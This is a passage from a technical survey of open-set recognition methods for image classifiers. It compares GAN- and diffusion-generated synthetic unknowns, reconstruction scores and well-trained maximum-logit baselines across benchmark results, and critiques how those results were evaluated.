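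The choice of validation set can still greatly affect performance. OpenGAN-0 trained on pixels had an AUROC of 0.993 on MNIST with a checkpoint selected on SVHN, but 0.550 with one selected on CIFAR-10. Kong and Ramanan warn that an unnoticed bias in the validation set could be catastrophic in practice.

### Unknown objects in the same photographs

OpenGAN's last experiment takes known and unknown examples from Cityscapes, which removes differences between collections. A segmentation network labels each pixel of a photograph with one of 19 classes, and the unknowns are pixels that belong to none of them, such as those showing a stroller. Known and unknown objects are therefore photographed with the same camera and often appear in the same image.

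Here OpenGAN-0 scored 0.709 on features and 0.549 on raw pixels, while a softmax threshold scored 0.721. When trained on real unknown pixels from other photographs, the binary classifier scored 0.861 and the full OpenGAN scored 0.885, so the generated features added 0.024. OpenGAN needed few of these photographs, scoring 0.761 with outlier pixels from ten and 0.866 with 100.

But the training outliers and the test unknowns come from the same leftover category, which includes bridges and the backs of traffic signs. The detector was therefore trained on many of the things it was supposed to flag as unknown. Some test objects were still new, including a street stall selling clothes, which Kong and Ramanan could not match to anything in the training images. A developer who has such outliers should probably use them, but the task is then close to ordinary classification with an extra class called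 "other".

### Generators that learn alongside the classifier

Two methods from 2021 are designed to generate harder examples without real outliers. Training alternates between the classifier and the generator, so the synthetic unknowns change as the classifier improves.

*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes ARPL, a classifier that learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class. The farther an image's features are from the reciprocal point for 4, the more probable it is that the image shows a 4. Unknown images tend to lie fairly close to all the reciprocal points. An extended version, ARPL+CS, adds a generator of "confusing samples", which maximises

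log D(G(z)) + β H(z).

The first term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real. H is the entropy of a softmax over the distances to the reciprocal points, and it is highest when all the distances are equal. Maximizing H only requires the image to fit all classes equally, whereas the counterfactual objective requires it to fit them all badly. The classifier then trains to raise H on the generated images.

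Adding confusing samples raised ARPL's AUROC on every setting of the common benchmark, but by only 0.001 on MNIST, 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.020 on TinyImageNet. With all of CIFAR-10 as the known data, they raised AUROC more when the unknown images came from SVHN (from 0.932 to 0.966) than when they came from CIFAR-100 (from 0.897 to 0.903).

Even these gains depended on ARPL+CS keeping separate batch normalisation statistics for real and generated images. Batch normalisation rescales a network's features by their mean and variance in each training batch. When the two kinds of image shared these statistics, the confusing samples lowered the AUROC to 0.909 on SVHN and 0.888 on CIFAR-100. Generated images evidently differ from real ones in ways that disturb the network, so it is more plausible that classifiers trained on synthetic unknowns learn to recognise traces of the generator. *OSSAR* (2024),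 which applies ARPL to surgical video, omits the confusing samples because useful ones were difficult to generate.

*Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (Jang and Kim, 2021) starts from known images that are hard to classify. A teacher network, trained in the usual way, measures its confidence on each training image. A student network then learns from softened labels, which give the correct class a probability between 0.7 and 1 and "unknown" the rest. Suppose the teacher's confidence, after softening, ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 over the images it classifies correctly. A messy 4 with a confidence of 0.5 is a quarter of the way up this range, so its label is 0.775 for "4" and 0.225 for "unknown".

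The "explorer" is a GAN whose generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real and the student classifies as unknown. The discriminator keeps learning to recognise the generator's latest images, so the generator has to keep changing what it makes. The student trains only on generated images for which every known class scores below 0.3. This filter removes accidental copies of known digits, but, like the counterfactual search, it also removes the unknowns that the student would confidently accept as known.

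In Jang and Kim's ablation, adding the explorer without the teacher did not improve results when the known classes were digits and the unknown ones were letters, and it made results slightly worse on CIFAR photographs. Adding both components helped more than adding the teacher alone. On the common benchmark, the complete system improved on their earlier classifier by only 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on TinyImageNet, but by 0.044 on CIFAR+10.

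### From captions to outliers

A text-to-image diffusion model can produce far more realistic pictures than these GANs. It converts a caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that steers the denoising. But people can't write captions for classes they haven't thought of.

*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) edits embeddings instead of using captions. Its method, Dream-OOD, trains an image encoder so that photographs of hens, for example, have embeddings close to that of the word "hen". It then picks photographs on the edge of the training data, adds random noise to their embeddings, and keeps the results that lie farthest from the known images. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, turns these embeddings into pictures, and a classifier learns to separate 100,000 of them from the real training images. *BOOD* (2025) instead pushes an image's features across the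 classifier's decision boundary before generating a picture. Another method, NCIS, replaces simple noise with a learned non-linear model of the known data.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that a small change to an embedding can change the picture a great deal or hardly at all, so they steer the denoising itself. Stable Diffusion starts from an ordinary caption, such as one asking for a high-quality image of a hen. At each step, GOOD passes the model's current estimate of the finished picture to a classifier trained on the known classes, then shifts the sample to make the picture more unusual. It uses two measures of how unusual the picture is.

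Image-level guidance raises the energy,

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x),

where f_k is the logit for class k. This moves the picture away from all the known classes at once. The classifier term in the counterfactual objective falls whenever E rises, so GOOD too will rarely produce an unknown that the classifier confidently accepts.

Feature-level guidance raises the distance from the picture's features to their k-th nearest neighbour among the training features. It tends to produce realistic pictures with odd details, such as a bird in a strange posture, while strong image-level guidance tends to produce surreal colours and materials. Gao and colleagues generate 23,000 images in total and mix many guidance strengths, because weak guidance just produces hens and strong guidance produces pictures that are too easy to reject.

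### How much the generated images contribute

The main test uses 100 ImageNet classes as the known data. The table shows the percentage of unknown images that each detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. NPOS generates its outliers as feature vectors, and the nearest-neighbour method uses none.

| Method | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average |
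|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 31.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 65.8 | 48.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.7 | 65.8 | 58.1 | 12.9 | 41.4 |
| NPOS | 53.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 | 44.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 38.8 |
| BOOD | 18.3 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 51.9 | 35.4 |
| NCIS | 20.7 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 44.8 | 33.9 |
| GOOD | 9.2 | 24.8 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 17.7 |

GOOD's reported error rate is about half that of NCIS, mostly because of a new rejection score that combines the energy with the nearest-neighbour distance at test time. Using the energy alone allows a fairer comparison with Dream-OOD and BOOD. GOOD's average error rate is then 30.8%, only 3.1 points lower than NCIS's, and its AUROC of 0.928 is slightly below NCIS's 0.933. The generated images still help, since the same classifier had an error rate of 48.7% without them.

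The combined score also requires information that a deployed system may not have. Its weights depend on how the nearest-neighbour distances in the whole test set differ from those of held-out known images. An image's score therefore depends on which other images are in the test set, and a system that receives images one at a time couldn't calculate it.

Methods that generate pictures are weak at rejecting textures. Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS wrongly accept about half of the texture images, while NPOS accepts 9% and nearest neighbours 13%. Gao and colleagues explain that textures are easy to separate from the known classes by their features, but that Stable Diffusion has trouble generating pictures with such features. A picture of a distorted hen still shows an object, so training on it does little to help the classifier reject close-ups of bark or knitting. GOOD accepts 19.5%, but its score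 includes a nearest-neighbour distance that detects textures well by itself, so this result doesn't show that GOOD has solved the problem.

Results with CIFAR-100 as the known data suggest that low-level statistics matter here too. GOOD wrongly accepted 0.07% of images from iSUN and 6.1% from resized LSUN, but 54.9% from Places. All three collections consist largely of scenes, so their content can't easily explain the gap. Resizing artefacts, like those that Tack and colleagues found in resized LSUN images, may be part of the reason. GOOD also shrinks its generated pictures to 32 pixels before passing them to the classifier, which may have learned to treat traces of shrinking as a sign of an unknown class.

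### Changing parts and naming what to avoid

In *The Finer the Better*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) generate unknowns by altering the details that identify a class. Their system, SeeCLIP, builds on CLIP and must both reject new classes and handle new visual styles, for instance when it is trained on photographs and paintings and tested on sketches.

SeeCLIP extracts four "semantic tokens" from each image, which in a picture of a dog tend to represent parts such as the ears and nose. It adds a little random noise to the tokens and gives them to Stable Diffusion with a prompt such as "A photo image of an unknown class". A negative prompt lists the names of all the known classes. In the usual form of this technique, the model predicts the noise in the picture once under each prompt and combines the predictions as

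ε̂ = (1 + β) ε_positive − β ε_negative,

which moves the result towards the first prompt and away from the second. Ideally, the picture resembles a dog overall but has details that no dog has.

Wang and colleagues also ran the same system with images from other generators, and the results give some indication of what makes synthetic unknowns useful. The H-score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and unknown classes, in percent, averaged over four datasets.

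| Source of the synthetic unknowns | H-score |
|---|---|
| OpenGAN | 88.8 |
| CuMix, which mixes known images | 91.4 |
| None | 93.5 |
| ODG-CLIP, an earlier diffusion method | 95.7 |
| SeeCLIP | 97.2 |

If the version without synthetic unknowns was otherwise trained the same way, poor synthetic examples are worse than none. Wang and colleagues emphasise closeness to the known classes, and say that ODG-CLIP's images are too far from them. But moving from CuMix to ODG-CLIP, which introduces a pretrained diffusion model, gains 4.3 points, while moving from ODG-CLIP to SeeCLIP gains only 1.5.

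### Knowledge imported with the generator

Stable Diffusion, like a pretrained encoder, may already have been trained on the unknown classes. Its five billion captioned training images almost certainly included many of the plants, animals and places that serve as unknowns in these tests. When GOOD pushes a picture away from "hen", the result could be a pheasant. The classifier would then learn to reject pheasants from pictures of pheasants, and a good score on unknown birds would reflect the generator's training data more than any ability to anticipate new classes. SeeCLIP has this problem with both its generator and CLIP.

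A small experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how this could happen. They used a diffusion model trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and a classifier trained on only five of them. Guiding the samples away from the classifier's five classes moved them towards the other five and the regions in between. This is evidence, as they argue, that the guidance is meaningful, but the diffusion model could produce the missing classes because it had been trained on them.

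In a control that bears on the objection, Du and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside their 100 known ones, and generated as many images as for Dream-OOD. The AUROC was 0.878, compared with 0.920 for Dream-OOD and 0.900 for a softmax threshold with no synthetic images. This suggests that realistic pictures of other real classes are not enough. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, images generated from class names again did worse than Dream-OOD, at 0.859 against 0.902.

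Realism and a supply of other classes are therefore not enough, and closeness to the known classes seems to matter. Du and colleagues' test of noise levels supports this, since very strong noise produced outliers too distant to help. Outliers can also be too close to the known classes. Averaging the embeddings of two known classes often produced images that still belonged to one of them, and the AUROC was 0.908.

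The control doesn't rule out imported knowledge, because both sets of pictures come from the same pretrained model. Dream-OOD may draw on that knowledge more selectively, by finding the real classes nearest to the known ones. The comparison also includes a GAN trained without outside images, which had an AUROC of only 0.670. But its pictures are much cruder, so the difference can't be attributed to knowledge alone. A better test would train the same diffusion model on only the known classes and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

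Another test is to use images unlike those on the web, such as surgical video or microscope slides. If the benefit comes from the generator's training data, it should shrink on these images. *BOOD* lists as a limitation that its performance may suffer on datasets far from the diffusion model's training data.

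## Comparison with a plain classifier when only the class changes

Most papers on reconstruction and synthetic unknowns compare their methods with the softmax threshold from 2018. Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman found in the published code that the network used for this baseline was trained for only 30 passes through its data. In *Open-Set Recognition*, they trained an ordinary classifier well and tested whether more elaborate methods still beat it. They also built a benchmark in which known and unknown examples differ in little besides their class.

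### Better training without any unknowns

On TinyImageNet, the 2018 threshold had an AUROC of 0.577. Vaze and colleagues kept the same small network, scored images by their largest logit, and improved the training in steps.

| Training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, random crops | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 0.766 |
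| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |

Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of its training images. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually at the start, and label smoothing sets the target for the correct class below 100%. None of these techniques uses information about unknown classes, yet together they raised the AUROC by 0.253 over the 2018 figure, compared with an earlier gain of 0.009 from counterfactual images on the same dataset.

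Closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across the common benchmark. Part of this must come from pooling the datasets, since an easy one like MNIST raises both numbers. But the correlation was at least 0.99 among ResNets of different sizes trained on ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers also have more trustworthy confidence. The theory behind this concerns errors on known classes, so it makes the link to unknown classes plausible but doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues later found that the relation between accuracy and OOD detection reversed on large datasets.

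### The maximum-logit score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so lowering every logit by 10 in the earlier example of the 7 changed none of the probabilities. Vaze and colleagues therefore use the largest logit itself,

S(x) = max_j v_j(x),

and reject the image if S is low. In the example, S falls from 4 to −6, so a threshold of 0 would accept the first image and reject the second.

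Ignoring a constant, the logit for class j is v_j = w_j · φ(x), where φ(x) is the image's features and w_j is the weights for that class, so doubling the features doubles every logit. Doubling logits of 2 and 1 lowers the training loss from 0.31 to 0.13 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 1.31 to 2.13 if the second is correct. Training therefore favours large features for images that the network classifies easily and small ones for images it may get wrong. Vaze and colleagues found that the features of known test images grew much more during training than those of unknown ones, as if the network treated unknown images like difficult known ones.

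This is only a tendency. In Huang and colleagues' test on ImageNet-30, a plain classifier's feature size separated known from unknown images worse than chance. On the common benchmark, replacing softmax confidence with the largest logit raised the AUROC by 0.035 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.003 on TinyImageNet.

### Retrained methods and copied figures

Vaze and colleagues applied the improved training to counterfactual images and ARPL+CS, two methods that use synthetic unknowns. All the AUROCs below come from their own runs.

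| Setting | Softmax | Maximum logit | Counterfactual images | ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.872 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.903 | 0.967 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.626 | 0.825 |

The weak networks of 2018 had held back both methods. Retraining raised the AUROC of counterfactual images on CIFAR-10 from 0.699 to 0.872, but it helped the softmax threshold more. The threshold now scored higher than counterfactual images in all six settings, reversing the 2018 result in each, although the margin on MNIST was only 0.001. Vaze and colleagues retrained the final classifier but not the GAN, so a better generator might change the result. The gap of 0.201 on TinyImageNet suggests that training on crude synthetic photographs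 made the classifier noticeably worse at detecting unknown classes.

The averages for ARPL+CS and the maximum logit differ by only 0.0003. In a later comparison with a larger network, Wang and colleagues used the maximum logit to score both ARPL+CS and an ordinary classifier. Over the four CIFAR and TinyImageNet settings, ARPL+CS averaged 0.923 and the ordinary classifier averaged 0.903. Higher closed-set accuracy may explain the gain on TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR+50 ARPL+CS gained 0.029 with almost identical accuracy. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the generated images, because ARPL+CS also replaces the ordinary classification loss.

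Vaze and colleagues did not retrain any method based on reconstruction error. They copied the scores for C2AE, CROSR and several others from earlier papers. The maximum logit beats even C2AE's high original scores in all six settings. But the copied CIFAR-10 score for the adversarial autoencoder by Sun, Zhang and colleagues is 0.953, which is higher than the maximum logit's.

Training every method with the same settings can also be unfair to a generative method. OpenHybrid, which measures the density of a classifier's features with a normalizing flow, has a published AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10. It did much worse when Vaze and colleagues retrained it with their own settings. They attribute this to the original training, which used about ten times as many passes over the data and much larger batches.

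### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Suppose a classifier is trained on two classes, Labradors and British Shorthairs. A poodle belongs to an unknown class if the classes are breeds, but to a known one if they are dogs and cats. Two classes are too few to show which is meant, and the four vehicle classes in CIFAR+10 are similarly ambiguous. Vaze and colleagues therefore built most of their benchmark from collections with many classes of one kind of thing. Training on 100 bird species, for example, gives a classifier good evidence of what counts as a new species.

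| Domain | Known classes | Easy unknowns | Hard unknowns | What a hard unknown shares with known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 | 68 | Visual attributes |
| Cars | 98 | 76 | 22 | Make and model, sometimes also body type |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 30 | Manufacturer, sometimes also family |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | A nearby place in the tree of categories |

For birds, the grading uses labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species has a vector that lists how often each attribute appears in its photographs, scaled to length one. The similarity of two species is the dot product of their vectors, and an unknown species is hard if it closely resembles at least one known species. Suppose there are only three attributes and one known species, with the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). An unknown species with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity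 of 0.96 and would be hard, while one with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.36 and would be easy.

Within each of the first three domains, all the images come from one collection and show the same kind of object. Resizing artefacts and overall smoothness should therefore help little in telling known classes from unknown ones, although some cues may remain, such as water behind a seabird. For these domains, Vaze and colleagues pretrained their network on unlabelled photographs of places instead of ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes. This reduces the risk that the network has already learned the unknown classes.

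The difficulty of the unknown classes affects the AUROC more than their number does. On ImageNet, moving from easy to hard unknowns lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.006.

### Generative methods on the new benchmark

Vaze and colleagues' results table for the new benchmark contains no generative method, only the maximum logit and ARPL without generated images. The maximum logit had AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.793 on the easy and hard bird splits, against 0.835 and 0.755 for ARPL. It also scored higher on aircraft, but ARPL scored slightly higher on ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues also tried training ARPL+CS on the fine-grained collections, which took a week on four GPUs. They report that it performed slightly worse than ARPL but give no figures.

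Wang and colleagues list lower scores for "ARPL+CS" than for a plain classifier on this benchmark's birds and aircraft, but these scores are probably not a test of synthetic unknowns. They match the scores that Vaze and colleagues reported for ARPL alone, and the caption of one table mentions only ARPL.

OpenGAN does poorly on the hard ImageNet classes in *RankOOD* (2025), which lists an AUROC of 0.551 for OpenGAN and 0.804 for a softmax threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same classes as unknowns in a shared protocol designed to stop methods from tuning on test images, and cites OpenGAN's paper as an example of that practice. The protocol selects checkpoints with separate outliers. If the *RankOOD* figures follow this protocol, OpenGAN could no longer use the unknown classes to choose its detector, which may explain much of the drop.

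Even real outliers can make a classifier worse at detecting unknown classes when they don't resemble those classes. When Wang and colleagues trained a bird classifier to be uncertain about photographs of places, its AUROC with the maximum logit as the score fell from 0.883 to 0.792 on easy unknown birds and from 0.793 to 0.738 on hard ones. Varied web photographs lowered it further, to 0.752 and 0.703. On the CIFAR-10 split, by contrast, real outliers had raised it from 0.925 to 0.963. Wang and colleagues found that the method works better when the outliers are closer to the test unknowns in feature space.

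The diffusion method SONA, introduced in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), is designed to generate close neighbours by changing the object in a known photograph while keeping much of its surroundings. To alter a picture of a barn, SONA adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model guided by labels. At each step it compares the model's predictions with and without the label "barn". In the parts of the picture where the predictions differ most, it pushes the picture away from "barn" and towards another label, such as "airliner". Where they differ least, it pushes the picture back towards the original. The classifier then learns to give the altered picture equal probabilities for all known classes, and it can't rely on the background to recognise that picture.

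With 200 ImageNet classes as known, SONA's AUROC averaged 0.885 over the hard ImageNet unknowns and NINCO, another collection of unfamiliar objects. That is about 0.06 higher than earlier methods and the strongest result here for adding synthetic unknowns to a capable classifier. But the diffusion model must already be able to depict the other labels. SONA also adds a training loss that makes the features of the original and altered pictures less dependent on each other, so the gain may not come from the generated pictures alone.

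### Blended images and unequal baselines

Synthetic images can also help when they aren't used as examples of unknown classes. Mixup, a common augmentation, averages two training images and their labels. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested SpHOR, a method that trains features to form compact, well-separated classes, with and without Mixup. With softmax confidence as the score, Mixup raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.844 on easy aircraft and from 0.701 to 0.722 on hard birds. It also raised closed-set accuracy, which may account for part of the gain. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that a related approach gained one to two percentage points over Vaze and colleagues' classifier.

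The main results in *SmoothOperator* include no reconstruction method and no synthetic unknowns. Bahavan and colleagues describe such methods as resource-intensive and sometimes unreliable near known classes. Comparing scores across papers is risky, because their ordinary classifier scored 0.732 on easy birds with a softmax threshold, while Wang and colleagues' scored 0.881 with the same type of network. Even the best score on easy birds in *SmoothOperator*, 0.832, is below the 0.883 that Vaze and colleagues reported for a plain classifier in 2021. None of the three papers includes C2AE, CROSR, CSSR, counterfactual images or diffusion reconstructors in its main results on this benchmark.

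### Unknowns that receive high confidence

AUROC averages over all unknowns and can hide the most dangerous errors. Chen and colleagues therefore take the unknown images with at least 90% confidence and measure the share that the system accepts. In their aircraft test, this share rose when they switched to the stronger DINOv2 encoder, so better features can make the failure worse. However, the two encoders produce high confidence on different unknown images, and with a softmax threshold the share depends only on how many of these images exceed the chosen cut-off.

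The matched comparison is more informative. It uses DINOv2 for every score and sets each threshold to reject the same share of known images. The table shows the percentage of high-confidence unknowns that the system still accepts.

| Score | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images rejected | 41% | 70% | 24% |
| Softmax | 26% | 33% | 85% |
| Maximum logit | 33% | 47% | 45% |
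| Residual | 34% | 7% | 32% |
| EGUR-A | 20% | 7% | 34% |

The residual is the distance between an image's features and their projection onto the main directions of the known features. This is PCA's reconstruction error, computed on features instead of pixels. EGUR-A, Chen and colleagues' method, combines the residual with checks on whether the test image is close to training images of its predicted class.

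On aircraft, the residual catches most of the unknowns that the classifier confidently accepts, which supports the idea that reconstruction adds information. But the system also rejects 70% of known aircraft images, so few people would want to use it. On birds, the residual does no better than the maximum logit. These classifiers are single layers on frozen features, so they did not get the thorough training that Vaze and colleagues recommend when using the maximum logit.

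### Inputs that a classifier overlooks

Reconstruction has a clearer advantage when an image's low-level features are unusual. Wang and colleagues measured the largest activation in successive parts of a network trained on some CIFAR-10 classes. New CIFAR-10 classes looked like known ones in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Images of house numbers differed early but looked more like known images in later layers. A score based only on the final layer can therefore miss evidence that a model of the pixels would use.

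The maximum logit can be worse at detecting random noise than photographs. When Vaze and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, its maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.777 for CIFAR-10 photographs but only 0.735 for random noise, which Glow's likelihood detects perfectly. Noise is not a new class, but a generative detector could usefully catch such inputs alongside a classifier.

The best controlled evidence that reconstruction helps reject new classes is still CSSR's gain over its own baseline on ImageNet, though the reconstruction error itself may not cause that gain.

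Plain classifiers can leave much more room for improvement on data other than photographs. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, tested seven scores, including the maximum logit, on recordings of brain activity. When they withheld one common seizure type from training, every score detected it only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. The best AUROC on rarer types was 0.66. They did not test reconstruction methods or synthetic unknowns, so it is unknown whether either would do better.
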